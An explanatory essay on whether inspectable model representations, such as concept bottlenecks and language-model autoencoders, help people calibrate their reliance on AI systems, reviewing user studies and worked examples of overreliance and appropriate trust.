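# Whether people can check human-understandable representations, and whether checking them calibrates trust in learned systems

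## What it means to inspect a representation and to trust a model appropriately

Machine-learning models, from chest X-ray readers to chatbots, turn each input into numbers and compute their answers from those numbers. Some researchers build models whose intermediate numbers stand for things a person can name. Others leave the model as it is and develop tools that translate its numbers into labels or plain sentences. Both groups often argue that people who can read what a model has recorded about an input can check it, and will learn by checking when to accept the model's answers.

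For inspection to calibrate people's trust in a model, the representation has to describe the model accurately, and people have to notice when something in it is wrong. Noticing also has to lead them to reject more of the model's wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. Some would rather have people rely on a model's measured track record. Others think inspection is worthwhile only where checking is easy, or would leave the checking to specialists.

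### One sentence on its way through a model

A toy model, invented here along with its numbers, decides whether a sentence belongs in the health section of a newspaper. Its input is "A study shows that exercise is good for health", a sentence that *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce its method. The model replaces each word with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. The numbers that one layer computes for one input are that layer's *activations*. The last layer before the answer produces four activations: 0.8, −1.3, 0.1 and 2.2. The model multiplies these by four weights that it learned in training (0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.9) and adds the products to get 2.74. This is above its cut-off of 1.5, so the model puts the sentence in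 the health section.

Those four numbers are a *representation*, the form in which a model holds information about an input between receiving it and answering. They are also an *embedding*, a representation made of a list of numbers, where similar inputs get similar lists. A sentence about jogging should get numbers close to these, while a sentence about bond yields should get quite different ones.

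A *feature* is one property that a representation records. It may be stored in a single coordinate. For example, the fourth number might be high whenever a sentence reports research. It may also lie along a direction, a weighted mix of several coordinates, in which case no single number shows it. A feature is a *concept* when people already have a name for it, such as "reports research" for a sentence or "striped chest" for a photograph of a bird. Some features may have no such name. A coordinate might respond, for instance, to medical words in short sentences without a comma.

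A person can see the four numbers in this toy model and redo the sum, but can't tell from the sentence whether −1.3 was the correct value for it. An ordinary embedding is opaque in this sense. An *inspectable representation* is one whose parts a person can read and compare with the input.

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) built an early example for text in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. Each coordinate of their embedding is a large language model's answer to a yes/no question about the input, such as "Does the input mention time?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the questions are whether the input is about health, whether it is about politics, and whether it describes research, Oda and colleagues' sentence becomes [1, 0, 1]. If the toy model uses this list instead of the four opaque numbers, with weights of 2, −1 and 1, the total is 3 and the sentence goes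 to the same section as before. But now anyone who has read the sentence can check the coordinates, and would see the mistake if the politics coordinate were 1. The reader can also set the health coordinate to 0 by hand, which lowers the total to 1 and takes the sentence out of the health section. Changing a concept's value by hand, to see how the model's answer changes or to correct it, is called an *intervention*.

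Benara and colleagues wanted to predict the brain responses of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner, and to know which properties of the language drove the prediction. GPT-4 wrote 674 candidate questions. A selection procedure could cut these to 29, and the resulting model still predicted slightly better than an older interpretable embedding with 985 coordinates. A person can therefore read a description of the entire model in a minute or two. On average the method predicted responses 26% better than the older embedding and 7% worse than the best opaque one. A 7% loss seems acceptable for that much legibility, at least in neuroscience, where interpretation is the goal.

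Even readable coordinates have problems, one of which is their number. To cover text in general, Oda and colleagues generated questions at several levels of detail, with 861 at the second level and 13,914 at the fourth. They measured the burden on a reader by counting questions. For a pair of similar sentences, they counted the questions answered "yes" for both. They reduced the burden by replacing groups of specific questions with a general one.

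The answers can also be wrong in ways the label doesn't show. Benara and colleagues found language models close to chance on the question "Is the input about math research?". The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and notation, and the models answered "yes" for most of them. A coordinate with that label records something more like "looks quantitative". The problem is subtler in Oda and colleagues' system. To save computation when the system is in use, small regression models, rather than a language model, predict each answer from an ordinary opaque embedding. A coordinate becomes 1 when the predicted probability of "yes" passes a threshold, and the system did best on their tasks with the threshold near 0.3. A coordinate can therefore show "yes" even when the predicted probability of "no" is higher. Oda and colleagues warn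 that a threshold set too low may widen the gap between the model's standard for "yes" and a human reader's.

A reader can catch a wrong value by looking at one input, but catching a wrong name takes many inputs, or some way of looking inside the model, because a wrong name may still fit a single input. A description of a model's state or computation is *faithful* if it is true, so a wrong name is a failure of faithfulness.

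A description can be correct about the input and still unfaithful to the model. *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) studies tools that explain an opaque model by describing its input as a readable list of ones and zeros, which mark whether each word of a sentence or patch of a picture is present. The tools then remove parts of the input and measure how the model's output changes. In one example, a classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Covering all but one of the patches, each with its own average colour, lowered the probability only to 77%, while covering the same patches in black lowered it to 9%. The list was identical both times, with one patch marked present and the rest absent. But the patches covered in their average colours were not really absent for the model, because outlines were still visible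 between the blocks of colour.

### Three kinds of readable output

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. For a photograph of a bird, the reader sees entries such as "striped chest: 0.9" and "hooked beak: 0.1", followed by a species, and can change any entry. The toy model with three questions has this structure. Designers choose the concept names in advance, but after training, a concept's value can still carry information that its name does not describe. Researchers call this *leakage*.

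Most large models have no such stage, but a *sparse autoencoder* can extract something readable from them after training. It is a separate network that learns to represent a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. The reader sees a short list of features, each with a strength and a label. A person or another model has to write each label after studying the inputs that activate the feature most strongly, which is sometimes difficult (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

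Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a method without a fixed set of features. Their *natural language autoencoder* is a pair of language models, one of which describes an activation in words while the other rebuilds the activation from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critical paper, notes that an English description takes the place of the code. The reader gets several short paragraphs about a single activation. In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to grab it, and took the activation at the end of that line. The description mentioned playful children's verse and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the word the joke would end on, although the model had not yet written the second line. It also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket that was not in the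 prompt.

Anybody with the prompt can see that the jacket is invented, but they can't use the prompt to check the claim about the rabbit, because that claim concerns what the model is about to do. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the developer's summary for general readers, acknowledges that errors about internal reasoning are harder to verify than errors about the text. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent corroboration before they fully believe them. Yes/no coordinates were easy both to read and to check, but prose, the easiest of these outputs to read, isn't necessarily the easiest to check.

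### Trust, reliance and what makes trust warranted

Research on automation established some of the vocabulary of trust long before language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, what the person does with the machine's output. Beliefs shape trust, which shapes the person's intention to rely on the machine, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't determine it, and workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is too much trouble.

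*Overreliance* is following a system when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Underreliance* is refusing to follow a system when it is right. In Lee and See's example, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Appropriate reliance* avoids both errors.

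*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is, both overall and case by case. Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust. They use "calibration" only for the match between a person's level of trust and what the machine can do. "Resolution" is how precisely trust separates more capable from less capable automation, and "specificity" is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. Someone could have the right level of trust and still not know which answers to doubt.

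The source of the trust also matters. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. A model is trustworthy only relative to a stated job, or "contract", that it can uphold. The paper gives the example of a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the model may well deserve this trust. But the trust is unwarranted even if the model performs well, because it would stay the same if someone damaged the model and left the interface alone.

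A questionnaire score cannot show whether trust is calibrated. Two people may both rate their trust at five out of seven, one because of the interface and the other because of the model's record, and a five doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Jacovi and Miller propose measuring trust, changing the model's real quality (by handicapping it, improving it, or swapping in one that is always right), and then measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

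Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated with how often they followed the advice at r = 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance, while those who relied more on the AI's explanations reported higher reliance. In an older result described by Lee and See, people who scored as more complacent about automation caught more of its failures in one condition than less complacent people did (53.4% against 18.7%).

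Jacovi and Miller's experiment is also limited, because a person can pass it without being able to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who reads "70% accurate" on the screen might follow the model 70% of the time, choosing the occasions at random, and follow it less often if the figure dropped to 60%. This trust passes the test because it responds to the model's quality. Jacovi and Miller do ask for more when the contract is correctness. On their account, the user must then have access to the patterns that separate the model's right cases from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way task, no better than chance, but whose explanation shows that it does much better on some kinds of input than on others. The explanation makes the model useful without improving its accuracy.

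They also name two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the model actually reached its answer and seeing that this matches one's own idea of how it should be reached. A layperson who doesn't know how an expert task should be done gains nothing from a transparent model, however simple. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as test results or a history of use. Users can also rely on an expert's opinion instead of their own judgement, but then the expert must be able to find what is wrong with the model. An *auditing game* can test this by having investigators look for a behaviour that someone trained into a model and hid from them.

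### Counting the answers people follow

If reliance is defined as behaviour, an experimenter can measure it by counting how often a person follows the model's answers. P(follow | model right) is the share of the model's right answers that the person follows, and P(follow | model wrong), the rate of overreliance, is the share of its wrong answers that the person follows. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. To measure belief, the experimenter asks the person how often the model is right and subtracts the model's actual accuracy from the answer. A guess of 90% for a model that is right 70% of the time gives a gap of 20 points.

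Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 two-way choices, and a person follows it 70 times and picks the other option 30 times. If the person decides at random when to follow it, they will on average follow 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. They will reject the other 21 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so they get 49 + 9 = 58 choices right on average. A second person also follows the model 70 times, but follows 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. This person rejects 7 right answers and 23 wrong ones, and so gets 63 + 23 = 86 choices right.

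| | Follows at random | Follows selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Times followed, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Share of right answers followed | 49 of 70 (70%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Share of wrong answers followed | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Team accuracy | 58% | 86% |

In both columns, the person follows the model 70% of the time, which matches its accuracy. Both people might also correctly estimate that accuracy, making the gap between estimated and actual accuracy zero, even though only the second person tells the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

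The first person would do better not to think about it at all, since someone who accepts every answer scores 70. In a two-way choice the team's score is the model's score, plus the wrong answers the person repairs, minus the right answers the person throws away. That gives 70 + 9 − 21 = 58 for one and 70 + 23 − 7 = 86 for the other. Doubt pays only when it catches more errors than it creates, and the better the model, the fewer errors there are to catch. (With more than two options it is harder still, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.)

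The total can also rise without any improvement in judgement. If the random follower follows 80 times instead of 70, the expected score rises from 58 to 62 because the model is right more often than not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers need to split their results by whether the advice was correct. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

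Not all studies report enough to make this split. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments selected for using an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, thirteen overreliance, and eight underreliance. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, which by itself doesn't show whether they were right to agree. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments.

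Raees and Papangelis also relay the objection that people can agree with a model without relying on it, which applies to the selective follower in the table. Someone who never looked at the model's answers, but knew the subject well enough to be right in 86 cases, could produce the same column. To rule this out, most of the experiments they reviewed have people answer first, then see the model's advice, then revise if they wish. The informative cases are those where the person and model initially disagree. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to the model's right answer. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the model is wrong. An expert who ignores the model scores zero on the first measure and 100% on the second, which distinguishes them from someone who follows it selectively.

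None of these numbers alone shows that inspection produced the result, because people can judge an answer by its plausibility or by what they know of the subject, without seeing any concepts or descriptions. To isolate the effect of inspection, researchers need to compare it with *label-only support*, a condition in which people see the model's answer but not its representation. If a group that reads the concepts reaches 86% accuracy and a label-only group does as well on the same cases, the concepts have not improved the team's accuracy.

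## The case that inspectable representations support calibrated trust

A person who sees only a model's answer can judge it by their own view of the question and by the model's past record. Neither shows what the model took into account this time. Advocates of inspectable representations think people need this information to know which answers to doubt. Rudin (2018) gives an influential version of the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For decisions such as parole and medical treatment, she wants developers to build models that people can read, instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards.

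According to Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, readable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and the decision may well be to distrust. They don't think models have to be readable in advertising, where little is at stake, or in software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a person can check the outline and redraw it.

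Someone who reads a representation might spot a wrong concept in one case and discount that answer, or see which features a model uses and work out where it will fail. A related argument is that if a model and a person treat the same things as similar, the person should be able to predict the model's behaviour accurately without reading its representations.

### Spotting a wrong concept in one case

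In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) imagine a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a model's help. An opaque model would give her only a grade, but theirs also gives her values for ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which radiologists themselves use to assign the grade. If she sees that a reported bone spur is only an artefact in the X-ray, she has a reason to doubt this particular grade. She can also correct the value and see what the grade becomes.

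Correcting an error has an advantage over rejecting the answer, because some errors leave the answer right. In the toy newspaper model, a wrong 1 for politics lowers the total only from 3 to 2, so the sentence stays in the health section, where it belongs, but a wrong 0 for health moves it out. A reader who rejected the answer after any error would reject a right answer in the first case. Correcting the entry would give the right answer in both.

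Koh and colleagues built such models by taking ordinary image networks, resizing one layer to have one unit per concept, and training those units to match human annotations. On the knee X-rays, their best models had a slightly lower typical error than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level severity scale). On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes as concepts, their best model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Using readable concepts therefore reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all on these tasks.

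When the researchers replaced some of the model's wrong concept values with the true ones, its accuracy rose well above the standard network's. But they simulated these corrections, so the result only shows how much someone who knew the true values could improve accuracy. A radiologist with a queue of X-rays might not spot the mistakes.

### Working out where a model will fail

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model, and gives an example in which measured accuracy was a misleading guide to whether to trust a model. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% right on posts kept out of its training. An explanation of one prediction showed that it depended on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and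 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts had the same quirk, so testing on them did not reveal the problem. Anyone who has seen the explanation can predict that the classifier will do badly on text from other sources.

Rudin describes a similar case in medicine, in which a neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word indicates the type of equipment, not the condition of the patient's lungs. A hospital that knew this would expect problems with the network after buying new equipment. Rudin claims that with a readable model, or even an opaque one with explanations, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed".

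Knowing what a model leaves out also helps people calibrate their trust in it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors, but the seriousness of the current charge isn't among them. Judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. She compares COMPAS with a three-rule model learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two models had similar false-alarm and miss rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can read the three rules in ten seconds and see that they don't use the current charge.

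*Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, but grants that it can require very little data. One explanation was enough to expose the atheism classifier's flaw, whereas a purely behavioural test would have needed a new set of posts, which someone would have collected only if they already suspected a problem. The paper also grants that interpretability works better than behavioural testing when nobody has specified in advance what the model must do.

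Rudin's most direct experience, though, is with developers inspecting models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from interpreting the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and retraining. This is good evidence that inspection improves models, but weaker evidence that it helps the people who later decide whether to accept a given answer.

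### Sharing a sense of similarity

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines *representational alignment* as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. To measure it, a researcher can show people three pictures, ask whether the first is more like the second or the third, and check whether the picture they choose is also closer to the first in the model's embedding. The more often it is, the better aligned the model is with people.

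Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, illustrate why shared representations could matter with a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist who watch the same experiment. The two know the same materials but group them so differently that they would struggle to draw the same lesson from it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call a shared representation a precursor to "comprehensible generalization". This bears on trust because someone who has seen a model get one case right will expect it to get similar cases right, and this expectation is reliable only if the model treats the same cases as similar. The person relies on their own sense of similarity rather than reading a description of the model's representation.

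Their theory concerns one party learning from another. Let ε be the chance that the two disagree about a random triplet of objects. Each comparison that the teacher passes on then reaches the learner like a bit over a line that flips it with probability ε, and the usable information per bit is

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

This is 1 when ε is 0, about 0.53 when ε is 0.1, and 0 when ε is 0.5. It is back to 0.53 when ε is 0.9, because a learner who knows that most bits arrive flipped can flip them back. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted that models with either very high or very low alignment would learn best from a few examples. They found this pattern across 491 vision models, which they compared with more than 425,000 human judgements. The highly aligned models also did better on photographs that fool most vision models, and on sketches and paintings of familiar objects.

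The advantage of very low alignment doesn't extend to trust. A person who assumes that a model shares their sense of similarity will predict its judgement correctly with probability 1 − ε, which is 90% when ε is 0.1 and 10% when ε is 0.9. Very low alignment would help only people who had learned to expect the opposite of their own judgement.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) write that human-aligned representations help to improve trust because people can better understand what the systems learn. They make this claim in one sentence of their review of earlier work and support it with a citation. In their own experiments, they gave simple learning agents similarity judgements from various language models and rewarded the agents for choosing, from a set of 50 actions, the ones that people had rated as more moral.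 Agents with more human-like similarities chose better and took fewer immoral actions, including among the 25 actions they had not met during learning. This suggests that alignment can make a model more trustworthy in one respect, but the experiments did not test the claim about trust, because no participant had to predict what an agent would do or decide whether to rely on it. Improving trust also differs from calibrating it, since more trust is an improvement only for people who had too little.

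Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves warn that aligned representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs. Even aligned outputs pose a problem. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) suggests that people might reasonably hand control to a model that makes mistakes where humans do, because they would lose nothing by it, but they would gain no accuracy either. If a model is wrong only in cases that its user would also get wrong, the user will predict its answers perfectly and accept every mistake. People can use similarity to judge which new cases a model will probably handle as they would, but it seems a poor way to find errors they can't already see.

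### Four premises

Checking concepts can calibrate trust only if the description is faithful, people notice its errors, they adjust their reliance to match, and errors in the representation accompany errors in the answer.

The same premises apply when someone reads a model's features to predict its failures. Here the "error" is a feature that shouldn't matter, like the word "Posting", and the answers in question are ones the model hasn't given yet. If the person relies on shared similarity, their own sense of what is alike must faithfully describe the model's.

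Rudin prefers readable models to explanations of opaque ones mainly because the explanations can be unfaithful. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well and be wrong about the reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so an approximation can use race even if the original doesn't. A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this problem because it computes its answer from the listed concept values, although leakage can make the concepts' names misleading.

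Errors may be harder to notice than the radiologist example suggests. Koh and colleagues found the bird annotations noisy and cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. "Black wings" is then the correct entry even for a crow whose wings are hidden in the photograph, so a reader who checks the entry against the photograph can't confirm it and may think it's a mistake.

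### How far an error should lower confidence

The premise that errors go together is easy to overlook, because it seems obvious that a model with wrong concepts will give wrong answers. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it. Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time, and that a reader sees a concept error in 60% of the cases where the answer is wrong and in 10% of those where it is right. Then

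P(right | error seen) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4.

Out of 100 answers, the numbers are as follows.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader sees an error | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Reader sees no error | 72 | 8 | 90% |

Before looking, the reader should be 80% confident in every answer. Afterwards, they should be 40% confident in some and 90% confident in the rest, so their trust is calibrated case by case. If errors were equally common beside right and wrong answers, say 30%, the reader would see 24 errors beside right answers and 6 beside wrong ones. The chance that an answer with an error is right would be 24 in 30, or 80%, the same as before, so finding the errors would not help the reader decide which answers to doubt.

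If the reader misses half of the errors in both kinds of case, their confidence after seeing an error should still be 40%, but their confidence after seeing none should be about 84% instead of 90%. A description with no visible errors is therefore weaker evidence for an inattentive reader.

How a reader should respond to an error also depends on the model's accuracy. In a two-way choice, a reader who picks the other option whenever they see an error repairs 12 answers in the table and spoils 8, which raises the score from 80 to 84. If the model were right 95% of the time, with the same error rates, the reader would repair 30 out of 1,000 answers and spoil 95. An answer with a visible error would still be right 76% of the time, so the reader should be less confident in it but still accept it. At these error rates, rejecting every answer with a visible error makes the team less accurate once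 the model's accuracy is above about 86%. It is then better to correct the concept and let the model recompute, as Koh and colleagues propose.

The bird-model data don't settle how strongly concept errors and wrong answers are correlated. The models got 3.1% to 3.4% of concept values wrong, an average of three or four of the 112 concepts per photograph. If the errors were spread evenly, nearly every photograph would have at least one, including the large majority that the model identified correctly, so finding one would be little evidence of a wrong answer. If they were all in the photographs that the best model misidentified, each of those would have about 17, and a reader could hardly miss them. The simulated corrections raised accuracy, so at least some concept errors must cause wrong answers, but a reader also needs to know how often similar errors accompany correct ones.

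### Wolves, huskies and unexpected cues

The best-known experiment in favour of inspection is also from Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier in effect detected snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart.

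Next, they saw the same ten photographs with explanations from LIME, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper. LIME removes parts of an input and measures how the output changes. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting altered pictures more when they are closer to the original, and displays the patches with the largest weights. For the snow detector, these were patches of background.

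| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly everyone found the flaw, and most of those who had trusted the classifier stopped. But the experiment leaves a gap in the evidence about calibration because it tested only a bad classifier. Any drop in trust counted as a success, so explanations that made people suspicious of everything would have produced the same numbers. The students also looked at the pictures twice, and there was no comparison group that took a second look without explanations. Finally, snow is an easy cue to spot because it is visible in the picture, and 12 of the 27 students already suspected it.

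Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artificial cues in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to a user who didn't know what to look for. They tested three methods: marking the parts of the input that mattered most, estimating the influence of named concepts, and ranking training examples by their influence on an answer. None was effective when the cue was unknown, and all did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Marking parts of the input also produced false alarms, pointing to a planted cue in models that didn't use it. The husky experiment could not have revealed false alarms, because it included no classifier that was free of a spurious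 cue.

Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty. They note that if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tint covers the whole image. Blur is similar. The result also fits Rudin's objection to explaining models after the fact, as all three methods do. But it counts against generalizing her remark that even an explained model would have revealed the "portable" problem.

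Later findings complicate both experiments. Sokol and Flach's Eskimo dog example showed that how much LIME hides when it blanks out a patch depends on the masking colour. They add that smaller patches tend to be more uniform in colour, so covering them with their own average colour hides even less. In reply to Adebayo and colleagues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) contends that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and offers a score for comparing methods on this task. But explanations of flawed and sound models might differ systematically without a person noticing. More recent user studies of concept bottlenecks, and of embeddings trained to match human similarity judgements, examine people's decisions directly.

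A built-in list of concepts doesn't prevent a model from relying on unexpected cues either. The knee model's ten clinical findings don't include the type of scanner. If such a model inferred bone spurs partly from a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its images, the radiologist would see "bone spur", and at that hospital the entry would usually be correct. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still have high concept accuracy on a skewed test set. The radiologist could notice the problem only when the model was used at a hospital where the mark and bone spurs no longer occurred together.

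## The case for trusting measured performance instead

A hospital could discover the scanner problem without reading any concepts, by testing the knee model on X-rays from several machines and finding that it makes more errors on some than on others. Sceptics of inspection think people should base their trust on measurements like this. A person deciding whether to accept an answer needs to know how often the model is right in similar cases, and a test measures that directly. Readable internals may only make the model feel familiar. Someone who can follow a calculation feels they understand it, and may trust the result more whether or not it deserves trust.

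Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, call this danger the "white-box paradox", in which an explanation leads people to believe wrong advice is reliable. They also describe the opposite error, in which an incoherent explanation puts people off correct advice. In both cases people respond to the quality of the explanation, which may have little to do with the quality of the advice.

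Measured performance can be a *track record*, the share of a model's past answers that were right, or a *confidence score*, the model's estimate that a particular answer is right. A good confidence score could help a reader identify doubtful answers as well as checking concepts would. In the earlier example, the model is right 80% of the time. By looking for concept errors, a reader could separate 100 of its answers into 80 with a 90% chance of being right and 20 with a 40% chance. If the model instead displayed accurate confidence scores of 90% beside the first 80 and 40% beside the other 20, the reader would know just as much about which answers to doubt, without having to know what a bone spur looks like. Inspection would be worth the effort only if it revealed something that the score left out.

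The sceptics claim that being able to read a model doesn't help people decide when to follow it, but that information about its performance does. The experiments support the first claim better than the second.

### Pricing apartments with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the negative claim in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants, all laypeople, estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway, and most also had help from a model. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of features like the one in the toy newspaper model.

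In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either no model or one of four presentations of a model. Each presentation either displayed the model's weights ("clear") or hid them ("black-box"), and the model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight. Both versions of the model explained 82% of the variation in prices, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for all but one of the test apartments. The four groups therefore got practically the same advice about the same apartments and differed only in what they could see of the model. The black-box groups had something close to label-only support.

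Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each, so they all had some experience of the model's accuracy. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Suppose someone guesses that the model will predict $1.3 million, sees that it predicts $1.0 million, and settles on $1.1 million for an apartment that sold for $1.2 million. Their *simulation error*, the gap between their guess and the model's prediction, is $300,000. A small simulation error suggests that the person understands how the model works. Their *deviation*, the gap between their own estimate and the model's prediction, is $100,000, and a small deviation means that they followed the model. Their *prediction error*, the gap between their own estimate and the actual price, is also $100,000.

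Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. On these, people who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output much better than the other groups did. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, because participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's, though more accurate than those of people who had no model.

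The experiment only weakly supports the idea that readability inflates trust. People with the clear two-feature model reported more confidence in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, but only by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, the gap was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

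The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predictions were far too high. Apartment 12, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Participants with a clear model could see the bathroom weight on their screens, yet their estimates stayed closer to the model's prediction than those of the black-box groups (p = 0.003).

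Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups didn't differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model on this apartment, but the clear groups' estimates were further from the actual sale price. People who had no model came closest to that price. The repeat experiment divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere, and found much the same pattern.

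### Why a clear model might hide a mistake

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

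where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is their final estimate and m is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.0 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Someone who starts at $1.0 million and stays there has a weight of zero. Both end up $200,000 away from the model, so deviation alone would not show that only one of them took its advice.

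Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Surprisingly, people with a clear model were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes on the unusual apartments.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the earlier experiments, participants could see their own guess about the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People who understood the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions well, so for the unusual apartments, the number in front of them was probably as inflated as the model's. In the third experiment, participants instead had an estimate they had made without the model.

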